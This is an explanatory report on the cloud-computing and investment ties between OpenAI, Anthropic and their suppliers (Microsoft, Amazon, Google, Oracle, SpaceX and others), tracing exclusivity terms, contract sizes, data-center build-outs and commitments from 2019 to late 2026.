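# OpenAI, Anthropic and Their Cloud Suppliers: Has Dependence on Single Partners Loosened?

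## How the labs came to depend on one or two clouds, 2019 to 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop large AI models. OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, makes its rival, Claude. Both need enormous amounts of computing power, and through 2024 they rented it from cloud companies, which run large data centers that customers use over the internet. The same cloud companies became the labs' largest funders. At the end of 2024, OpenAI ran almost entirely on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, while Anthropic split its work between Amazon and Google.

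Since January 2025 both labs have signed contracts with many more suppliers. How much freer this has made them depends on their early contracts, which covered much more than machines.

### Why a lab rents its computing

An AI lab needs computing power for training, which fits a model's billions of internal numbers to a vast body of text and other data, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer users. Both take specialized chips, mostly from the American company Nvidia, that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, points out that the owner of the chips also needs buildings to house them, networks to connect them, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

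Few young companies could pay to train the largest AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in the next two years. OpenAI's revenue in 2023 was $2 billion, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI.

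Renting also shifts the risk of unused computers to the cloud company, which can bear it more easily. In an internal document that FTC staff read, one cloud company wrote that it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner ran out of money. A lab with an idle data center would have a harder time finding customers for it.

The labs rent computing from two kinds of companies, hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the few companies that run computing at the largest scale: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and, in most recent counts, Oracle. Meta kept its machines for its own use in these years. The others rented out AI chips and also sold storage, databases and business software. Amazon and Google also designed AI chips, Trainium and the TPU (tensor processing unit), which customers could use only through the designer's cloud. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave,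 that mainly rent out AI chips. They can replace a hyperscaler as a source of machines, but they lack a comparable base of business customers a lab might sell to.

Frontier labs, which build the most capable models, mostly lack the ordinary cloud customer's freedom to pay only for what it uses and leave when it likes. In 2023 AI developers waited months for chips on the major clouds, and one told reporters that nobody could get them without an existing contract or payment in advance. The labs therefore signed multi-year contracts with cloud companies that wanted more from them than rental fees.

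### Four ties between a lab and its partner

Computing supply is the plainest tie. A lab that stops getting machines can neither train its next model nor serve its users. Some contract terms pull the tie tighter:

- Exclusivity bars a lab from buying computing from, or selling its models through, anyone but the named partner.
- A right of first refusal is weaker: the partner may take a new contract before the lab gives it to another supplier.
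- A minimum-spend commitment is a sum the lab must pay over the contract's term even if it uses less computing.

The cloud partner may also sell the lab's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run a service through which businesses can use many companies' AI models from an existing cloud account (Amazon's is Bedrock, Google's is Vertex AI). This brings the lab customers it would otherwise have to find itself, but the cloud company holds their accounts and can bargain over price, timing and promotion. The FTC staff found at least one partnership in which the lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud equivalent to those on its own service, and could not release a new model on its own service first.

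A licence lets the partner use the lab's models, and sometimes the research behind them, in its own products, which weakens any threat by the lab to leave. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation."

Investment, in cash or computing credit, also ties the labs to their cloud suppliers. It buys the supplier a share of the profits and sometimes a say in decisions, though much of its influence may come from the prospect of further investment. In 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. GeekWire found this in the deposition of Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president.

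A lab and its cloud supplier can trade one of these ties for another. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud work, but the same deal left it with a 27% stake in OpenAI, rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032 and a promise of $250 billion in Azure purchases. Counting a lab's suppliers would capture the loss of the right of first refusal but miss the other terms.

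### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI had used three clouds before it committed to one. It started on Amazon's, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million, and moved to Microsoft's Azure in late 2016. When it wanted 10,000 servers in 2017 to train a system for the video game Dota 2, Microsoft balked at the cost and OpenAI took the project to Google. GeekWire drew this history from more than 200 documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which Musk's side selected to support its case. In one document, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, complained that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the type of chip that Nvidia sells.

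OpenAI stopped shopping around for cloud suppliers in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option for a second billion, and received exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing and preferred licensing some of its technology to becoming a product company. Microsoft (2019) announced that OpenAI would move its services to Azure.

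Under another term, which the announcements left out, major decisions at OpenAI's new for-profit arm, including any merger or change of structure, needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it had an effective veto without a seat on the board.

Microsoft built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI, and in 2020 it took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained on their joint system. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, which it did not disclose until January 2023, when it added another $10 billion. Microsoft (2023) stated that Azure would "power all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services" (an API lets other companies' software use a model). The total came to about $13 billion, on which Microsoft's planners aimed for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's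 *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, had told colleagues in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the main financial gain would come from Azure revenue.

Relying on a single supplier caused problems for OpenAI almost at once. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched, Altman texted Nadella that "we are just so out of capacity." OpenAI could serve 6 million users a day, had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up, and could not move the overflow to another cloud. The arrangement was also risky for Microsoft. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and that it had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" for its core technology.

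Musk's lawyers argued that the veto amounted to control. According to GeekWire, Michael Wetter, a Microsoft deal-maker, acknowledged under their questioning that Microsoft had at one time supplied 98% of the for-profit arm's capital, but he also testified that it had never rejected a request for approval. The lack of rejections is weaker evidence against control than it seems, because people who need a partner's consent tend not to propose what the partner would refuse.

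November 2023 is a better test, with mixed results. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, which learned of it minutes before he did. Within days, Microsoft had a new subsidiary ready to take in OpenAI's staff, and Altman was asking Nadella's opinion of candidates for a new board. Nadella objected to two who had ties to competitors. He later testified, correctly, that the board could have ignored him, but doing so would have meant defying the company that supplied OpenAI's computing and most of its capital.

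The first exception to Azure's exclusivity came in June 2024, when Oracle, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would extend the Azure platform to Oracle's data centers to give OpenAI more capacity (Oracle, 2024). OpenAI would still reach Oracle's machines through Azure. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then clarified that it would use Oracle for inference and "other needs," while pre-training of its frontier models, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data, would stay on supercomputers built with Microsoft.

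### Anthropic between Google and Amazon

Anthropic had worked with Google since its founding in 2021 and had been an Amazon customer since the same year. In February 2023, Google Cloud (2023) announced that Anthropic had chosen it as its "preferred cloud provider" and that Google would build large clusters of TPUs and GPUs for Anthropic. Meyer (2023) put Google's investment at $300 million for a reported 10% stake, but later press reports put it at $550 million. In October 2023, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more.

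By then Anthropic had a second backer. In September Amazon promised up to $4 billion and announced that its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would become Anthropic's "primary cloud provider" for critical work. Anthropic planned to run most of its workloads on AWS, train future models on Amazon's Trainium chips and help design later versions of them. Anthropic's own announcement, *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*, added that the company would use Amazon's chips "in addition to existing solutions," a qualification that Amazon had left out. Six weeks later Google Cloud's *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023) announced that Anthropic would also run inference on Google's latest TPUs.

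In November 2024, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, which named AWS its "primary training partner" as well as its primary cloud. Amazon also gained a limited sales advantage. For a period after each new Claude model came out, only AWS customers could adapt it with their own data. Anthropic could still buy from both companies, though, because "preferred" and "primary" did not mean exclusive.

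Amazon and Google also had less control over Anthropic than Microsoft had over OpenAI. Microsoft's investment came with approval rights, whereas Amazon and Google took non-voting shares. Google held about 14% of Anthropic in 2026, and its contract capped the stake at 15%, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). But Anthropic's two alternatives were both hyperscalers that held large stakes in it and developed competing models.

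### What US and UK regulators found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over information on their partnerships. Its staff worked from what the companies had supplied by September and published their report in January 2025. They did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. To protect trade secrets they also withheld many names and figures, so a typical finding holds for "at least one" partnership without identifying it. For the sums involved they relied on press reports and the companies' announcements:

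| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Lab's promised spending on the partner's cloud | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the second $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff described this as "circular spending", in which the cloud company invests and the lab pays much of the money back in cloud fees. On these figures, Anthropic had promised Google more than Google had promised to invest. One cloud company had claimed in public that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud contract, but the staff found internal documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked. One company had listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Such an investment is partly a prepayment for computing, and it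 costs the investor less than the headline sum.

The partners' control rights varied. Some had the right to advise the lab or to be told of important decisions in advance, and Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. The staff also found that "multiple" partnerships restricted the lab's dealings with other clouds or companies. They studied only three partnerships, two of them Anthropic's, so at least one of Anthropic's contracts must have contained such a restriction, even if the press releases didn't mention it.

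Even a lab with no such restriction would find it expensive to move. Anthropic's 2023 contract committed it to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. Software also makes moving harder. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, run only on Nvidia chips, and Amazon's equivalent works only with Amazon's chips. A lab that changes chips has to rewrite the code that controls them, and if the chip is a Trainium or a TPU, it has to change clouds too. To show how long a move can take, the staff noted that OpenAI was still moving to Azure 17 months after the 2019 deal. Their only evidence is one change to the public code of GPT-2, an older model, labeled "move to azure."

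The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened merger inquiries into both of Anthropic's partnerships in 2024 and had closed them by the time the FTC staff reported. In March 2025 it ended its review of Microsoft and OpenAI because it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

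## OpenAI's move to several suppliers, 2025 to 2026

Azure stopped being OpenAI's exclusive computing supplier on January 21, 2025, with two announcements. In one, OpenAI and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, presented Stargate, a new company that would build data centers in the United States for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) said that Stargate "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would start on the first $100 billion immediately. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations. Oracle and the investment firm MGX were the other initial shareholders. The partners were still finalizing their agreements, so the $500 billion was a statement of intent.

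Microsoft (2025) announced that it would no longer be the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's new computing capacity but would have a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could look to other suppliers. It had also approved OpenAI's plan to build more capacity, mainly for research and training. The rest of the contract would run to 2030, including Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and Azure's exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API, which prevented other clouds from selling the API. OpenAI had also made a large new Azure commitment, but neither company disclosed its size.

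### The contracts of 2025

Over the next ten months OpenAI made deals with seven suppliers, on very different terms:

| Supplier | Date | Size | Term | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | March to September 2025 | $22.4 billion | Five years for the first contract | Contract |
| Oracle | Mid-2025 | About $300 billion | Five years | Contract |
| Nvidia | September 2025 | At least 10 GW of systems; Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion | None fixed | Letter of intent |
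| AMD | October 2025 | 6 GW of GPUs | Several years | Agreement, with conditional share warrants |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 GW of custom chips | To the end of 2029 | Term sheet, an outline of a later contract |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion of Azure services | Not announced | Contract |
| Amazon | November 2025 | $38 billion | Seven years | Contract |

OpenAI signed first with CoreWeave, in a March contract worth up to $11.9 billion. Two extensions raised the total to the $22.4 billion listed in BTW Media's *OpenAI IPO turns compute procurement into a market test*. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed in the summer to run services on Google's cloud. Microsoft held its right of first refusal throughout these months, so it presumably declined to supply this capacity, which fits Nadella's testimony about its limited means.

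Oracle's contract is the largest, and Oracle disclosed it without naming the customer. In a filing of June 30, 2025, quoted by capefearadvisors in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, Oracle reported a cloud contract that would bring in more than $30 billion a year from its fiscal year 2028, which begins in June 2027. In September, insiders told The Wall Street Journal that the contract was worth $300 billion over five years, as DIGITIMES noted, and OpenAI used that figure publicly later that month. It averages $60 billion a year, twice the minimum in Oracle's filing.

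Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom promised to supply OpenAI with chips. Under its letter of intent, Nvidia would invest in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI deployed Nvidia's systems, and much of the money would therefore have returned to Nvidia through chip sales. The letter was not binding on either company, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later stressed (Fortune, 2026). By February 2026, investors were worried about a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia might back away from the $100 billion plan, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026).

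OpenAI plans to deploy 6 GW of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, as confirmed by Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that advised OpenAI. As part of the deal, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it deploys the chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. OpenAI's deal with Broadcom covers chips that OpenAI designs and Broadcom helps to develop and supply.

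AMD's and Broadcom's chips give OpenAI an alternative to Nvidia. Unlike Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips in earlier years, they don't tie the buyer to the designer's cloud. OpenAI still has to adapt its software to them and find data centers to house them. None of the three chip suppliers agreed to provide the buildings, power and cooling. Their deals total 26 GW, while the seven US Stargate sites surveyed in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, have a planned capacity of a little over 9 GW. OpenAI narrowed that gap in planned capacity in August 2026, when it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). It still depends on other companies to build and finance the space.

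The widely repeated total of $1.15 trillion for OpenAI's commitments therefore isn't all firm. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, attributes it to the same seven suppliers and says the commitments "do not flex downward," but that can't be true of a letter of intent. The Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave contracts add up to about $610 billion. The other $540 billion must be an estimate of the value of the three chip deals, whose main terms were in gigawatts rather than dollars.

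OpenAI's firm commitments appear to be lower. Its accounts showed about $665 billion of purchase commitments at the end of March 2026, mostly for computing, according to reporting by The Information summarized in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. OpenAI's capital spending that quarter was only $46 million. It had many more suppliers than in 2024, but it was still renting nearly all its computing.

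### What Microsoft gave up and kept in October 2025

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft had a say over such changes and gave its support as part of a new contract. OpenAI (2025) published the main terms on October 28.

Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing supply, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. This was probably a good trade for Microsoft. It had already let other companies take much of OpenAI's new business, so it lost an option it seldom wanted to use and gained a very large order. OpenAI became free to choose its next supplier, but it had committed a large part of its future budget to Azure.

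The terms for selling OpenAI's products changed less. Azure kept exclusive hosting of the API, including API products that OpenAI developed with other companies, but OpenAI could offer the API to US national security customers wherever they kept their data. Other customers that ran their software on Amazon's cloud still had to get the API from OpenAI or Microsoft. OpenAI could put its non-API products on any cloud.

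Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products was extended to 2032 and would now cover models built after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when a panel of independent experts verified AGI, whichever came first. Several of Microsoft's rights, including API exclusivity, would end at AGI, and the panel meant that OpenAI could no longer end them just by declaring it had reached that point. However, Microsoft lost any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

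Microsoft held about 27% of the new corporation, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Under the deal, Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

OpenAI used its new freedom within a week, signing the $38 billion contract with Amazon on November 3. The contract gave it immediate use of Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centers. The investor Tunguz reports that the companies aimed to have all the planned capacity running by the end of 2026. The contract was worth about $5.4 billion a year, much less than Oracle's, and it left OpenAI as reliant on Nvidia as before. But it brought OpenAI back to Azure's largest rival, Amazon, which it had left in 2016.

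### Amazon's investment and the April 2026 amendment

The October terms lasted six months. In February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon announced a much wider partnership, which Foley describes. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, nearly four times what Microsoft had put in since 2019. OpenAI planned to use 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips, its first major commitment to a cloud company's own processors. Amazon would also become the only outside cloud provider to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for businesses to build and manage teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision).

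The sales plan strained OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. OpenAI was allowed to sell non-API products through Amazon and could argue that Frontier was one, but agents call a model repeatedly, as developers do through the API. Microsoft objected to the deal but did not sue. A lawsuit would have been awkward because Microsoft owned about a quarter of OpenAI and stood to gain from Amazon's money. OpenAI also had a strong reason to settle, because Amazon had not yet paid most of that money. Amazon put up $15 billion when OpenAI closed its $122 billion funding round and left the other $35 billion for later, according to Peers in *OpenAI's Fundraising; The (Dismal) IPO Class of 2021*.

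On April 27, 2026, the two companies amended their contract again. OpenAI (2026) listed these changes:

- OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- New products still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft is unable to provide what they need and decides against doing so.
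- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

In return for what it gave up, Microsoft's income from OpenAI no longer depended on when anyone declared AGI, and it could keep all the revenue from OpenAI models it sold itself. The announcement included neither the percentage nor the cap, so outsiders cannot work out what OpenAI's new freedom cost. The value of "first on Azure" is also hard to judge, because OpenAI did not state how long the head start would last. A lead of several months could decide where a business customer runs its software, but a few hours would matter little.

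Foley saw the amendment as Microsoft's approval of what was already happening. That is fair for computing, where OpenAI had used several suppliers for a year, but the amendment did change sales by allowing Amazon and Google to offer OpenAI's main models to customers who had never used Azure.

### Selling through rival clouds

Amazon moved first, putting OpenAI's models on Bedrock, its service for AI models, and later adding more. In November 2026, businesses could also buy ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's online marketplace, and Oracle's US customers could buy access to the API, according to Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*. Large companies often commit in advance to spending a certain amount with a cloud provider, and they can use that money for OpenAI's products. They then need no new supplier contract and sometimes no additional budget.

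Google Cloud announced on October 21, 2026, that it would offer OpenAI's models, which compete directly with Google's Gemini. That put OpenAI on all three major US clouds (Fried, *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, 2026), though general availability was still weeks away. At first Google admitted only invited customers, who could test three models but not use them in finished products (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview*, 2026). A month later OpenAI's head of partnerships, Colleen Kapase, told Haranas that the Google arrangement amounted to "a few pilots with a few customers."

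Kapase said that business with Amazon and Oracle was growing, but neither OpenAI nor Amazon had published sales figures by late October, so it is unclear how much revenue has moved away from Azure. The clouds may also gain some bargaining power. Mike Leone, an analyst who spoke to Fried, expects that once every cloud has the top models, the advantage will go to the one that best handles a customer's data, governance and costs. OpenAI would then sell its models through more clouds, but alongside its competitors' models on each one.

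### What the suppliers had built by December 2026

Stargate began as a single company with a $500 billion plan, but its US sites have several builders and two main hardware owners. Epoch AI expects Oracle to own the hardware at five of the seven sites and SoftBank at the other two, and estimates that Oracle's sites account for about 85% of the planned capacity. OpenAI has reduced its need for Microsoft partly by coming to depend heavily on Oracle.

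Abilene, in Texas, was the only one of the seven known to be running at the start of December 2026. Its first building began full operation in September 2025. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that four of the eight buildings were running, but Oracle reported only 200 megawatts that month, enough for two. By September Oracle had delivered six buildings, with 618 megawatts for the computers themselves.

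Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two came into service around November 1, which would bring the site to 824 megawatts and the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips. The estimate may again be slightly early, because Oracle called the campus "nearly complete" on November 20. The finished site will draw about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling and other needs, which is an eighth of the planned US total.

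In 2026, Oracle hosted some of OpenAI's most important work. According to Oracle, OpenAI trained its Astra model at Abilene. In 2024, OpenAI had still reserved such training for the supercomputers it built with Microsoft.

OpenAI has also dropped a plan to expand Abilene, its main alternative to Microsoft, to 2.1 GW. It decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighboring 900 MW site.

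The next site likely to open is in Shackelford County, also in Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* used construction filings to project that the first building would open in August 2027. In November 2026, Oracle expected the handover of Nvidia's newest racks there within weeks. Both timelines could be right, since installing and testing the machines takes months.

Three more Oracle sites are further behind:

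- In New Mexico, a shortage of gas for the site's fuel cells could delay the opening by a year or two, according to SemiAnalysis research relayed by ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026).
- The Wisconsin site may miss its planned opening in the second half of 2027, because the builders of its power connection still lacked a permit in October, as ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026) reported.
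- In Michigan, the contractor Walbridge broke ground on a $16 billion campus, according to Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*.

The first building at SoftBank's site in Milam County, Texas, was due in October 2026. SoftBank's Ohio site is mainly a server factory and will add at most 0.3 GW.

Oracle has to pay for much of this before OpenAI's payments arrive. Oracle reported that its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was negative $23.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026. In February it had announced plans to raise about $50 billion through debt and new shares, and said it did not expect to sell more bonds that year. In November it raised another $20 billion in debt and equity.

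Other companies finance part of the cost. Banks led by JPMorgan Chase and Mitsubishi UFJ arranged $38 billion of loans for Vantage, which is developing the Shackelford and Wisconsin campuses and plans to lease them to Oracle. Some of Oracle's AI customers pay for hardware in advance or bring their own, which had saved Oracle $75 billion in spending, according to TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines*. Oracle also borrows from its equipment suppliers.

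On November 20, 2026, Oracle said it had all the money it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Oracle posted the statement one minute after the stock market closed and dismissed in advance any media report to the contrary. The claim covers Oracle's ability to build but not OpenAI's ability to pay. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, which starts in December 2027.

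## Anthropic's move to several suppliers, 2025 to 2026

At the start of 2025, Anthropic had no exclusive contract and already bought computing from both Amazon and Google. Over the next two years it added Microsoft, SpaceX, Broadcom, AMD and several smaller companies. Outsiders know far more about its contracts than about OpenAI's because Anthropic had to describe its main obligations in a prospectus before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed the prospectus on October 26 and revised it several times before the sale.

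Anthropic spread its work less widely than this list suggests. In the first nine months of 2026, it got most of its computing power from a handful of cloud companies and other suppliers under long-term contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

### One model on four kinds of chips

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It can copy the model from one kind of chip to another, but the software that does the calculations is harder to move. Engineers write separate versions of the most heavily used routines, called kernels, to suit each chip's memory and arithmetic units. They must also rework how they split the model across thousands of chips, because each manufacturer connects its machines differently. And since chips can round numbers in slightly different ways,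 engineers must check that Claude gives equally good answers on all of them.

Anthropic has also built software, which it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", that assigns jobs to different chips according to price and performance. Anthropic told investors that this software took "years of significant investment to build" and that it reduces dependence on any one supplier (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

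Anthropic's ability to run the same work on competing chips plausibly helps it resist price increases. But the threat to leave is mostly useful when Anthropic negotiates its next contract. It can't move work to chips it hasn't rented, and chips were scarce in 2026. Moving work also saves nothing if Anthropic still owes the old supplier a fixed minimum. And it has to pay engineers to maintain several versions of its software, even in years when it moves very little work.

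OpenAI instead rented mostly Nvidia chips in 2025, which made changing clouds easier but kept it dependent on Nvidia.

### From Project Rainier to SpaceX

Anthropic's largest known site in 2025 was Project Rainier, an Indiana campus that Amazon filled with its Trainium2 chips. Amazon announced the project in December 2024 and opened it in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates its capacity at the end of 2025 as about 500,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's median estimate for all of Anthropic's computing at that date is 1.19 million. Rainier would therefore be roughly 42% of the total, but the two figures are separate estimates, and the true share could be well above or below that. Anthropic also rented chips from Amazon at other sites, so it depended on Amazon for more than Rainier's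 share.

In October 2025 Anthropic expanded its partnership with Google, its other main partner, in a deal for up to one million TPUs. A month later it added Microsoft as a supplier. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Three weeks earlier, Microsoft's new contract with OpenAI had confirmed that Microsoft could work with other AI developers. Anthropic's deal with Microsoft also made Claude available to Azure customers, so Anthropic was selling through all three major US clouds almost a year before OpenAI.

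Demand then exceeded these plans. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and in April the company signed for several more gigawatts of capacity from each of its two older partners, Amazon and Google. The Google deal also included Broadcom, which helps develop TPUs. Amazon aimed to bring 1 GW of Trainium capacity online by the end of the year, but most of the new capacity from both deals would take longer. Anthropic also signed with CoreWeave in April.

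SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, could provide chips much sooner because it had taken over his AI lab, xAI, which had built two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of the first one, Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. By June the contracts covered about 325,000 GPUs across both sites, at $1.25 billion a month. By October Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reconstructs these changes from the two companies' filings and announcements.

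### What Anthropic owes and when it can leave

Anthropic has promised its three cloud suppliers minimum payments regardless of how much computing it uses. Its contracts with SpaceX have a much higher price per month but an earlier exit:

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem |
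| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

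Some of these sums changed during the IPO. The Google minimum was $114.5 billion in the October filing (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). On November 2, Anthropic raised it to $121.3 billion and also listed $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The next amendment, on November 10, did not change the Google and Amazon figures. The final prospectus, dated November 19, raised the Microsoft figure to $47.2 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Adding it Up*).

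If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. Finding a cheaper supplier or losing sales doesn't entitle it to leave. So although Anthropic can choose which of its three clouds runs each job, it has little choice about whom to pay until 2033.

Spread evenly over their terms, the three minimums together come to about $35 billion a year, compared with about $37 billion at SpaceX's full rate. But little of the $120.5 billion is firmly committed. If Anthropic gave notice as early as it could, both contracts would end by the end of May 2027, and it would owe SpaceX less than $20 billion for the months from December 2026.

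Anthropic seems to pay a high price for this flexibility. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It blamed this spending for much of the quarter's $567 million operating loss (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). Anthropic didn't name the seller, but SpaceX received almost exactly $5.0 billion that quarter from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

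SpaceX can also end the contracts on 90 days' notice. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's," and SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Anthropic could therefore lose hundreds of thousands of GPUs in spring 2027, when it might struggle to replace them.

By November 10, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Besides the cloud contracts and the SpaceX deal, these include contracts with smaller suppliers such as the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda. The total excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031.

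Part of the $900.9 billion is also uncertain. A week earlier, when the total was $895.4 billion, Anthropic said that about $213.8 billion of it was for arrangements that could be terminated or that still depended on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to raise money or get permits. It expected to pay nearly all of that amount after September 2027.

Anthropic can probably meet its bills for the next year. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the public offering. The longer commitments are riskier because most of its customers pay by use and can leave at short notice, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of future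 revenue under contract. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand falls short.

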